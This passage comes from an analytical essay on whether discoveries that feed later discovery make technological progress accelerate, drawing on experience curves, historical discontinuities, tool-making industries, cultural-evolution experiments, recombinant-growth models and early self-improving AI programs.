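Gradual improvement also shows up in manufacturing costs. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a constant fraction each time the total number built doubled. This pattern is called an experience curve. If a product's cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling and the 1,000th unit costs $100 to make, the 2,000th costs $80, the 4,000th costs $64 and the millionth costs about $11.

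If the factory makes 1,000 units a year, the next three doublings take one, two and four years, so costs fall ever more slowly. If production grows exponentially, the doublings come at regular intervals and costs fall at a constant percentage rate. As with chips, steady exponential progress requires steadily growing effort, which here means production.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested this pattern on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies and computer hardware. They fitted several formulas to the data up to a given date and checked how well each predicted later costs. Wright's formula did best, but a formula in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year did almost as well. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because production of most of these technologies was growing roughly exponentially.

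The 62 technologies are good evidence that many improvements can add up to large gains over a long time, but they do not prove that making more of something lowers its cost. Research may have caused much of the fall in costs, and falling prices may have led people to buy more. Those extra sales would create a feedback loop, because they add to experience, which lowers costs again. If costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of total production, and prices follow costs, the growth of total production would speed up only if each 20 percent price cut more than doubled annual sales. Few products are likely to have customers that responsive, so many industries can have this feedback loop without their progress accelerating.

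### When findings add researchers

In all these cases, the number of researchers grew mostly because companies and governments hired more of them, and better chips or corn contributed little to that growth. If AI research were fully automated, however, better AI would itself add to the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the automated workforce 100-fold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

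The figures for chips show why falling productivity would not necessarily stop such a loop. In a decade, transistor counts rose 32-fold, while the number of researchers needed to keep up the pace only doubled. If each doubling of the transistor count had also doubled the number of chip researchers, and they had not duplicated one another's work, the industry would have had 32 times as many researchers after a 32-fold improvement. Even with each researcher half as productive as before, the technology would have been improving 16 times as fast.

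The same arrangement would not have sustained growth in corn yields. By the time yields had doubled, maintaining the earlier percentage growth rate would have taken about 23 times as many researchers, by the broader measure of crop research. If the number of researchers had only doubled as yields doubled, growth would have slowed to about an eleventh of its earlier rate. Productivity per researcher falls in both examples, but progress accelerates for chips because the number of researchers grows faster than their productivity falls.

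## Sudden jumps and tools that helped to make better tools

Growth rates averaged over decades can hide sudden jumps in a technology. If a learner can suddenly become much faster by applying its own findings, some of the largest jumps in history might show signs of this. We can also look at tools that people used to make better versions of the same tools, and check whether progress in those fields sped up.

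### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the ratings of chess programs. For each new data point, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the improvement had arrived. In their example, a technology at 600 units has been improving by two units a year. Five years later, an invention raises it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took five, so the improvement came 95 years early. The researchers recorded every jump of more than 10 years and classed jumps of at least 100 years as large.

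They found 88 jumps, 39 of them large, but many were in trends with too little reliable data for a surprising point to mean much. Only 14 of the large jumps stood clearly outside the earlier trend. Ten events produced all 14, and 12 of the 38 trends had at least one. On average, these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

Two of the trends were about AI. The ratings of chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current AI boom, was less than ten years ahead of its trend. However, the contest had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

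A jump can equal many years of progress simply because earlier progress was slow. In 1987 a new superconductor (a material that carries electricity without resistance when cold enough) raised the highest working temperature by about 57 degrees. That equals 140 years of progress at the earlier pace of 0.41 degrees a year, but only ten years at the pace that followed, 5.7 degrees a year.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers expect. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships. But warship size had grown more like a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Super-exponential growth can therefore look like a series of jumps to someone who expects an exponential.

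### What caused the clear, large jumps

The explanations in this table come mostly from Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, and several of them are guesses.

| Event | What improved | Jump in years | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
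| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A new cable after the first had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany accepted poor accuracy for long range |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
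| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 | Heavy demand and a new theory of design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | A new source of energy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| YBa2Cu3O7 superconductor, 1987 | Working temperature | 140 | A new family of materials |

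Self-application doesn't seem to explain any of these. The *Great Eastern* did lay the second telegraph cable, so one record-breaker helped another, but Grace doubts that the job needed such a huge ship. The superconductor comes closest to a feedback loop in discovery. In 1986 researchers found that a ceramic could superconduct at about 30 degrees above absolute zero, and by 1988 similar materials had taken the record to about 125 degrees. The first finding clearly sped up the next few, but by giving researchers a new group of materials to search rather than a better tool for searching.

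The flight and the missile show how steady progress can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Aircraft didn't have the range to cross until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. The Atlantic speed record therefore jumped, even though aircraft had been getting faster gradually for years. Anyone who had followed both the speed and the range of aircraft could have predicted this.

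AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump in explosive power to the difference between chemical and nuclear energy, rather than to the chain reaction inside the bomb, which people often connect with it. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, notes that a given mass typically stores about a hundred thousand times more nuclear energy than chemical energy, with almost nothing in between. Even a poor nuclear bomb would therefore have broken the record by a huge margin. The chain reaction multiplied neutrons but did not speed up the research that produced the bomb. That research had a budget of about $23 billion in 2018 money.

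The jump in explosive power per dollar was also much smaller, if there was one. AI Impacts estimates that an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT. The comparison is rough, because the first figure leaves out most of the cost of development and the second covers only the explosive material. But it fits a wider pattern, in which trends in single features of products, such as a ship's size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while the other trends had 0.7. A sudden rise in an AI system's score on one benchmark could similarly exaggerate how much more useful the system has become.

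Jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of growth. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. Faster growth can also begin without a clear jump. After printing arrived in Europe, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, although no single data point stood out much. Grace describes the link between jumps and faster growth as a quick observation that needs checking. Even if the link holds, a move to a new steady rate is different from growth that keeps speeding up.

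### The bias towards famous cases

Twelve trends out of 38 is probably far too high a rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for cases that people thought were discontinuous and offered rewards for suggestions. In its account of the method, AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and that large jumps are likely to be heavily overrepresented.

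*A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower estimate. It counts "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guesses that a closer look would confirm a third of them as large and clear, which would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent. It concludes that even this may be too high. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because one technology can have several trends, but large jumps are probably uncommon.

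This bias matters less for the question of what causes jumps. Searching for dramatic cases should have made it easier to find a tool that suddenly advanced by improving itself, but the table contains none. Still, ten events are a small sample, and none involved a machine that could do research, so they are weak evidence about what such a machine would do.

A list of famous tools has a similar bias because people remember the tools that succeeded, so it should show more acceleration than a random sample would. The five cases below differ in how much of the work the tool did and in how long one improvement took to help produce the next.

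### Machine tools

A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a lathe, that cuts or shapes metal. Machine tools make parts for other machines, including other machine tools. Thomson (2010) finds in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* that American firms had almost no machine tools in 1820 and more than a million in 1930.

The loop mostly operated in firms that used machine tools to make other products. Brown and Sharpe, a Rhode Island company, needed better equipment for making sewing machines, and its founder Joseph Brown also took requests from a rifle factory. He developed an improved lathe, a versatile milling machine, a cutter that kept its shape when sharpened, and a grinding machine. The company used all four in its own work and sold them to others, then kept improving them as customers asked for more speed and precision.

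An improvement in one part often exposed a weakness in another. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, mentions a Cincinnati company that had to redesign its cutters because they failed before the machines driving them reached full power. Around 1900, harder steel made it possible to cut twice as fast, but manufacturers had to spend years redesigning their machines to benefit. Rosenberg complains that economists pay too much attention to dramatic breakthroughs and too little to the accumulation of small improvements.

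Each pass through this loop could take decades, because factories kept their machines so long. Around 1930, about 40 percent of American metalworking equipment was at least ten years old. Duke and Brand (1981) report in *Cyclical behavior of productivity in the machine tool industry* that machine tool makers began using numerical control, in which coded instructions guide the cutting, in the mid-1950s. By the late 1970s, only 2 percent of the machine tools in the United States had it.

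Machine tools also did only part of the work, since people designed and assembled the machines. Duke and Brand point out that machine tool makers generally couldn't use the mass production their products made possible elsewhere, because they built complicated machines in small batches.

Thomson's patent counts show fast growth but no sustained acceleration. American inventors received about 4 patents a year for metalworking lathes around 1850, 25 around 1870 and 92 around 1920. The number doubled about every 8 years until 1870 and about every 26 years after that. Patents per worker in the machinery industry roughly doubled between 1850 and 1870, then fell by more than half. Patent counts leave out many inventions and weight trivial and important ones equally, so they could hide some acceleration in quality.

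From 1958 to 1980, output per hour in the machine tool industry rose by 1.1 percent a year, compared with 2.8 percent in manufacturing as a whole. Weak demand was partly to blame, since firms kept skilled workers during slumps even with little for them to do. The figure also measures how efficiently people built the tools, not how good the tools were. Numerical control, for example, cut machining time by 35 to 50 percent for the customers who had it. Even so, machine tool makers use their own products to make more tools, and their productivity still grew more slowly than that of the industries that bought from them.

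Brown and Sharpe's experience supports Hanson's view that leaks keep a leader from pulling away. Almost 70 percent of the 106 prominent workers whom Thomson traced moved to other firms, and Brown and Sharpe used only a fifth of the 872 patents the group received. In 1900 the company made less than 3 percent of the country's machine tools.

### Compilers and programming tools

Programmers build most of the tools that programmers use. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies Rosenberg's ideas to computing and notes that the main customers in some parts of the industry are technologists. These customers can immediately use a better tool to make other tools.

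Compilers are an unusually pure case because many of them translate their own code. In 1962, Timothy Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the programming language Lisp in Lisp and had it compile itself. Developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, do something similar. They use an existing compiler to build the new version, use the result to build the new version again, and then repeat that step once more. To catch errors, they compare the second and third builds, which should be identical. Compiling itself once can make the compiler faster, but further rounds change nothing until a person improves its code.

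Decades ago, a compiler could already recompile itself in minutes. But people take much longer to find the next improvement, and a faster compiler barely helps them find it. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting made a deliberately rough estimate that advances in compilers had doubled the speed of programs about every 18 years, a gain of about 4 percent a year. Hardware was then doubling in speed about every 18 months.

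Compilers gave programmers a larger gain by letting them write in languages closer to mathematics or English. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, reported that most observers credited these languages with at least a fivefold rise in productivity. He did not expect another single development to bring a tenfold gain within a decade. He argued that tools had already removed most of the labour of expressing a program, leaving the harder labour of deciding exactly what it should do. If deciding takes more than a tenth of the total effort, removing everything else can't make programmers ten times as productive.

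This is Aghion's calculation applied to software. It explains why a loop with a very short generation time could run for sixty years without accelerating sharply. But Brooks's limit depends on people making the decisions, so it would no longer apply to a tool that could also make them.

### Chip-design software

Chip designers had a stronger reason to use their own products. In 1971, engineers drew the Intel 4004, a processor with 2,300 transistors, largely by hand. Nobody could draw a chip with billions of transistors that way. Designers now describe what a chip should do, and software running on earlier chips works out the circuits, arranges them and simulates the chip before anyone manufactures it.

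Each pass through this loop usually takes several years, because engineers have to design a chip, a factory has to produce it, and toolmakers have to adapt their software to the computers that use it. The software covers a large share of the design work but much less of the manufacturing, where progress depends on optics, chemistry and very expensive machines.

The tools improved quickly but fell behind what the factories could make. In the late 1990s SEMATECH, a consortium of chip makers, estimated that the number of transistors on a leading logic chip was rising by 58 percent a year, while the number that one engineer could design was rising by 21 percent. Over ten years, those rates would make chips 97 times as complex and engineers less than 7 times as productive. Design teams would have to grow 14-fold unless they reused old designs, as many did.

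Transistor counts kept growing at about the same exponential rate, so the feedback from chips to design software did not speed up their growth. Without that feedback, though, progress would probably have slowed badly.

### Engelbart's bootstrapping

Douglas Engelbart set out to create a feedback loop. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he proposed giving people computers, methods and training to help them solve complex problems. He wanted to start with computer programmers, because anything that made them more effective would also help them build the next version of the system. He called this strategy bootstrapping.

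Engelbart later divided an organisation's work into three levels. A car company's A work is making cars, its B work is improving how it makes cars, and its C work is improving how it does B work. He thought organisations neglected the C level, where gains could compound.

Douglas Engelbart's laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute wrote its programs and reports in the system it was building. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared on-screen editing, years before most people had seen a computer. The team could try out a software change soon after writing it, but people took much longer to learn the complicated system and change how they worked with it. The system also helped mainly with writing, organising and sharing, so its users still had to think of the improvements themselves.

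Nobody measured whether the laboratory's rate of invention rose, so we can't tell from its history how strong the loop was. There was no outward sign of runaway progress. Several of its researchers left for Xerox in the early 1970s, and the institute sold the system later in the decade. Many of the ideas succeeded elsewhere, developed by people who did not adopt bootstrapping as a strategy.

### Hybrid corn

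The economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing" in a 1957 study of how it spread across the United States. Breeders had invented a procedure for producing new varieties. They fertilised corn plants with their own pollen for several generations to produce uniform lines, and then crossed selected lines. The best crosses yielded roughly 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn. A hybrid that did well in Iowa might fail in Alabama, so breeders had to repeat the process for each region.

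Growth in American corn yields sped up. According to Bob Nielsen, an agronomist at Purdue University, yields stayed at around 26 bushels an acre from the 1860s to the 1930s, then rose by about 0.8 bushels a year until the mid-1950s and by about 1.9 bushels a year after that. Some of the rise came from fertiliser, machinery and denser planting. The corn breeder Donald Duvick attributed about half of the long-run gain to breeding.

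The growth rate therefore rose from almost zero to about 3 percent a year, then fell as yields grew. An extra 1.9 bushels a year was about 4 percent when yields were in the forties, but it is only about 1 percent now that they are around 180.

The loop was weak because higher-yielding corn did not make breeding any faster. Breeders did use their best lines as parents for the next generation, so each success gave them better material. But each cycle took most of a decade at first, with years of inbreeding followed by field trials. Hybrid corn is a good example of a new method that makes discovery much faster in one field and then runs into diminishing returns.

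### The mathematics results of 2026

It is easy to mistake a sudden rise in discoveries for a process in which each discovery helps produce the next. Mathematics had such a rise in the autumn of 2026. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

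These results show that AI's ability to do mathematics had risen very quickly, but not that the mathematics caused the rise. A proof about prime numbers does not change the training or abilities of the model that found it.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that it made progress on about 9 percent of them. If the model worked on each problem separately, solving one would not have helped it with the next. Running the same model on the rest would probably produce fewer results, because few problems within its reach would remain. That would look like a spike followed by a slowdown, until a better model arrived. The first aircraft able to cross the Atlantic produced a similar burst, when years of earlier progress suddenly counted towards a new record.

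Mathematical results can still lead to further discoveries. A theorem can serve as a step in later proofs, and many published results already assumed some version of the Riemann hypothesis. This helps both human and AI mathematicians, but only with problems that need the theorem. Computer-checked proofs can also go into a shared library, where later provers can build on them without checking them again, much as a machinist can start from a more accurate lathe. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents took 24 days to produce a checked version of a proof that had filled about 15,000 pages.

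The results could improve AI if developers trained new models on the proofs, or if the mathematics led to more efficient ways of training and running them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, found faster code for training the models it runs on. Very few theorems are so directly useful to AI. Training on checked proofs could have a broader effect, since the checker shows which of the model's attempts succeeded. But each round takes at least as long as a training run, and a model that gets better at proofs may not get better at research whose results no computer can check.

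## Experiments with people and simulated inventors

In historical data, we can rarely separate the effect of reusing earlier findings from that of having more people or money. Experimenters can hold the number of participants and their working time constant, and vary only what participants can learn from earlier attempts.

### Chains of builders

In the best-known design, people take turns at a task, and each newcomer can learn from earlier participants. In *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2008), Caldwell and Millen asked ten chains of ten people to make paper aeroplanes that would fly as far as possible. Each person spent five minutes watching earlier builders and then five minutes building. Finished planes stayed on display with their distances written beside them. Another ten chains built towers out of spaghetti and modelling clay.

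The first planes flew 2.3 metres on average and the tenth flew 7.1 metres. The towers grew from 34 to 53 centimetres. Later builders clearly benefited from earlier work, at least with the planes, but it is hard to tell how the rate of improvement changed. Each builder added about 54 centimetres to the flight if the gains were equal, or about 14 percent if they were proportional. The tenth planes differed so much between chains that their average is uncertain by about a metre, twice the typical gain from one builder to the next. Caldwell and Millen's trend test checked only whether later planes tended to fly farther than earlier ones, so it would give a positive result whether improvement was speeding up, steady or levelling off. One hint of levelling off is that planes from different chains came to look more alike, as they would if builders were approaching the same few good designs.

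*Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* points out that most people have folded paper planes before, so some of the improvement may have come from what they already knew. In another paper-plane experiment, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people who worked alone and reused only what they learned from their own attempts improved about as much as chains of people in which each person saw one earlier builder's planes.

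These tasks contain only half of a feedback loop, because a good plane gives the next builder a better starting point but doesn't make that builder any quicker at finding improvements. Everyone has the same five minutes and much the same skill. For progress to accelerate, improvements would have to get larger or easier to find as the designs got better.

### Larger groups

Kremer's model of population growth assumed that more people make more inventions. Derex and colleagues tested a similar idea with a computer game in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013). According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, they divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one on the screen in each of 15 rounds.

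Larger groups held on to more complex skills, which makes sense if people often make mistakes when copying. Suppose each person has a 30 percent chance of reproducing a difficult net correctly. The chance that at least one person succeeds is 51 percent in a group of two and 99.7 percent in a group of 16, and the others can then copy whoever succeeded. Much of the benefit of larger groups in this game therefore came from preserving what people already knew, rather than from discovering faster.

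Even that benefit is disputed. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups performed worse. Other experiments have had mixed results. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, gave chains of people a jigsaw to solve. People placed more pieces correctly over successive generations when each person saw three half-finished puzzles from the previous generation, but not when they saw one. In contrast, paper planes flew farther over time when people saw one earlier builder's planes, but not when they saw the planes of two or four, perhaps because there was too much to remember. The results may differ because it is easier to combine the correct pieces from three jigsaws than to merge four ways of folding a sheet of paper.

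Such results also complicate Kremer's use of Tasmania as evidence. Tasmanians stopped making bone tools, but *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites an archaeological review which argues that their technology did not become simpler overall, because they kept making more complex things, including canoes.

Working with others can still make a large difference. In a game about building virtual totems, 18 percent of people working alone built one, compared with 87 percent of those in groups of six who could see everything the others did. But six people also make more attempts than one, so part of the difference comes from having more people, as when a field adds researchers.

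### Groups that share too early

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) has the clearest improvement curves. Players mixed three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for a virtual virus. They began with six ingredients, which allow 56 mixtures. One especially good mixture unlocked a new ingredient, A1, and another unlocked B1. Mixtures with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and mixtures with B1 could lead to B2 and then B3. Players needed both A3 and B3 to get any further.

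Each group had six players, and each player had 72 attempts. In fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after every attempt. In partly connected groups, the players worked in three pairs, and from the 36th attempt on, individual players occasionally visited another pair.

| | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| Found B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
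| Found both | 0% | 58.3% |

Fully connected groups improved faster at first, but they reached their best remedies after about 35 attempts on average and then stopped improving. Players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so the whole group was soon refining one line of remedies, and switching to the other line would have meant accepting lower scores for a while. Partly connected groups started more slowly, but their scores rose again once visitors began to carry ingredients between pairs. Every group that found both A3 and B3 later combined them.

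If Derex and Boyd had stopped the game halfway, the fully connected groups would have looked like the better inventors. A plateau or an early lead in a short experiment can therefore be temporary. The result also gives some support to Trammell's worry that copies of one AI researcher would share its biases. A hundred copies that immediately adopted one another's best idea might behave like a fully connected group.

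But the advantage of partial isolation depends on the game. Derex and Boyd mention an earlier experiment in which more connected groups did better at searching a map with many peaks. Players could jump to any point on the map at any time, so nobody was stuck on one path. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* (2021) re-examined such experiments with simulations and found that the best network under some conditions was the worst under others.

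### A faster wheel, no better understood

Findings about how something works should help people improve it. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), using a wheel that rolled down a sloping rail. Participants could slide four weights along its spokes to make it go faster. According to the CNRS, the French national research organisation, the wheel rolls faster when the weights are near the axle, and it accelerates more at the start when its centre of mass is high.

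To measure understanding, the researchers showed participants ten pairs of wheels and asked them to predict which wheel in each pair would be faster. The wheels got faster over successive generations, but people's understanding did not improve. Participants could copy a good arrangement, change it slightly and keep the change if it worked, without knowing why it worked.

In one version, people could also pass on their theories about the wheel, but this had no noticeable effect on the pace of improvement. Most of the theories were about a single obvious feature, such as how close the weights were to the axle, and people who inherited such a theory explored fewer arrangements. This is one of the more direct tests of whether a deeper kind of finding speeds up later discovery, and there was no speedup because the theories were poor. A learner that searches using its own mistaken conclusions may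 slow itself down.

A better theory might have helped. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* mentions another study with the same framework in which understanding did lead to more improvement. The wheel also has only four weights, so one arrangement must be the fastest and improvement has to level off near it. Small adjustments are enough to find a good arrangement of four weights, but might not be in a field where most changes make things worse.

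### When the order of findings decides the result

In the experiments so far, learners mostly reused other people's work. In *Powering up causal generalization*, Zhao, Bramley and Lucas (2022) studied what happens when one person reuses their own earlier conclusion, a process they call conceptual bootstrapping.

Participants watched an animated egg, marked with stripes and spots, bump into a stick made of segments and change its length. The rule was to multiply the number of segments by the number of stripes, then subtract the number of spots. For example, an egg with two stripes and one spot changed a stick of three segments into a stick of five.

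Everyone saw six examples in two batches of three. For one group, the eggs in the first batch had only stripes, so people could work out the multiplication before they had to think about spots. The other group saw the same two batches in the opposite order. All six examples then stayed on the screen, so both groups ended up with the same evidence.

The three researchers later repeated the experiment with the roles of stripes and spots swapped. Across both versions, with 330 participants in total, 38 percent of those who saw the simple batch first described the full rule, compared with 6 percent of those who saw it second. Of those in the first group who had worked out the multiplication from the first batch, 79 percent went on to find the whole rule. When the harder batch came first, 89 percent of people gave complicated explanations, and half of them kept their explanation or made it more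 complicated after seeing the simple cases.

Zhao and colleagues explain this with a computer model that stores each useful idea as a single unit. Once the model has stored "stripes times segments", it needs only one subtraction to complete the full rule. Without that idea, it has to build the whole rule from small parts, and there are far too many possibilities to search. A rival model that couldn't store its findings did not reproduce the effect of order, because once it had seen all the evidence, it was likely to find the rule whichever order the evidence came in.

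This is strong evidence that reusing an earlier finding can make a much harder one possible, but it is little evidence about acceleration, because the participants took only one step from a simple idea to a more complex one. The experimenters also chose the order of the examples. A scientist who encounters the complicated cases first may not know which simpler problem would help, and an early wrong answer can do lasting harm.

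### Circuits made out of circuits

A computer program can take many more such steps. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) describes a program that invents logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0 or 1 into outputs of 0 or 1. It usually started with a single component, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. At each step it wired together up to a dozen existing components at random, then compared the result with a list of goals, such as adding two numbers.

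If the new circuit came closer to a goal than any earlier one, or did the same job with fewer parts, the program kept it and could use it later as a component. Even partly correct circuits could be useful. For example, one circuit got two of the three digits right when adding two-digit binary numbers, and the program later built a correct adder by attaching parts that fixed the third.

When given a list of goals suited to addition, the program took at most 64,000 steps to build a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. There are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with that many inputs and outputs, so the program had practically no chance of finding the right one without reusing earlier circuits.

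Progress was slow at first and then came in clusters. Soon after the program found a circuit for OR, which outputs 1 if either input is 1, it found versions with three, four and five inputs. This resembles the cascades Yudkowsky described.

Arthur and Polak then removed the full adder from the list of goals but kept all the goals for simpler circuits and larger adders. A full adder is a circuit that adds two digits and a carried digit, as people do in each column when they add on paper. Without this goal, the program failed to find a circuit for adding even two-digit numbers in a million steps. It also did worse when they replaced the intermediate goals with random functions of similar size.

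The choice of goals also affected speed. With a broad list, the program sometimes took over 675,000 steps to build a four-digit adder because it also worked on many other kinds of circuit. With a narrow list, it built adders quickly but ended up with few circuits that would be useful for anything else.

The simulated inventor therefore needed to reuse its own inventions, but that was not enough. It also needed a series of goals, each reachable from the one before, which Arthur and Polak could supply because they already knew how adders work. Real inventors often get intermediate goals from customers, as Brown and Sharpe did with machine tools. Researchers working on an unsolved problem may have no such series of goals.

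The program also never improved its search method. It wired parts together at random throughout, so all of its progress came from better parts. The simulation therefore could not show whether an inventor that also improved its method would keep speeding up, and the program's list of goals would eventually have run out anyway.

### Why combinations could explode

If new ideas are combinations of old ones, each idea adds to the number of possible combinations. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on long-run innovation, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which can form 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of the pairs lead to something useful, researchers who test them all get 49 new ideas, which they can combine with the old ones and with one another. The table continues the calculation, rounding down each time.

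| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful new ideas | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 40% |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 51% |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 89% |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 214% |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | 840% |

For three rounds, this looks like ordinary exponential growth. Then growth becomes much faster, although the success rate never changes and nobody gets better at research. A seventh round would have about 153 million new pairs to test.

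The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that this need not happen, because growth is limited less by our ability to come up with ideas than by our ability to turn a huge number of possible ones into something usable. If the researchers in the table could test only 10,000 pairs a round, the limit would make no difference in the first two rounds. From the third round on, they would find 100 useful ideas each time. They would start the seventh round with 609 ideas instead of 17,591, and the number of ideas would be growing by a smaller percentage each round. If the number of pairs they could test grew by 10 percent each round, the number of useful ideas they found would also grow by 10 percent each round, no matter how many more combinations were possible.

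In Weitzman's model, new ideas raise output, and society spends part of that output on testing more ideas. Growth can then settle at a steady exponential rate. The essay estimates that, at a million dollars per test, the entire American economy of 2020 could have paid for 21 million tests, far fewer than the seventh round needs.

In 2021, Charles Jones offered a different explanation of steady growth. In his model, ideas vary in quality, and very good ones are extremely rare. If their quality follows a bell curve, researchers have to try about two combinations to beat a technology of average quality, about six to beat one that is one standard deviation better than average, and more than three million to beat one that is five standard deviations better. The number of combinations grows extremely fast, but so does the difficulty of finding an improvement, and the two can cancel out. This works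 only if researchers can sort through the combinations without effort, because progress slows if each one takes real effort to check.

The two models differ on what a much better searcher could achieve. In 2018, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl concluded that AI could speed up discovery for a time in fields with too many combinations for people to search but not too many for machines. In the long run they expected any searcher to fall behind, since 266 ideas can form about as many combinations of all sizes as there are atoms in the observable universe. That argument seems weaker than it sounds, because a good researcher never looks at most combinations. Progress depends on how well the researcher can guess which ones are worth testing.

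Weitzman's limit probably matters more for a fast take-off. If AI systems can test ideas themselves, as when a computer checks a proof, testing capacity can grow along with the supply of ideas. But if each test needs a long training run or a clinical trial, having many more good ideas will mostly mean that more of them are waiting to be tested.

### From small tasks to open-ended science

The plateaus in these experiments don't show that science must level off, because the tasks had built-in limits. A jigsaw is complete when the last piece is in place, and Derex and Boyd decided in advance how good each remedy could be. Chip designers in 1971 faced no such preset limit, and transistor counts later doubled more than twenty times.

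The lack of sustained acceleration is also weak evidence, because most of the experiments lasted minutes or hours and none of the participants could do much to improve their own memory or speed. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* warns that any simplified simulation of this kind should be interpreted cautiously. A critique of the wheel experiments, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), adds that moving weights on a screen is very different from making tools for survival, and that all the participants had learned some physics at school.

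The experiments are better evidence against the idea that reusing findings always makes progress very fast. If it did, it should have done so in simple tasks where people could see at once whether a change had worked. Reuse had no effect when people passed on poor theories about the wheel, but it made an otherwise hopeless search succeed when Arthur and Polak's program had suitable goals. Much of this variation came from details of the task and of how people shared their findings.

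A direct test for acceleration would compare two learners with the same task and resources, only one of which could use its findings to change how it searches. It would need enough rounds to show whether the time between equal improvements kept shrinking. People learn too slowly and tire too soon for that, but AI programs that keep libraries of learned skills can run for thousands of rounds, with the library switched on or off.

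## Experiments with AI programs that reuse or rewrite their own methods

Some AI programs store their solutions and use them as parts of later ones, as Arthur and Polak's circuit-designing program did. Others also rewrite their own search code, so one finding can change how they search for the next.

### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM in the mid-1970s to explore elementary mathematics. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb. It repeatedly picked the most promising task on its list and applied the relevant rules to change a concept or look for examples of it. It then rated the result and added new tasks to the list. AM came up with the concepts of numbers, multiplication and primes, but after that its new concepts became less and less interesting.

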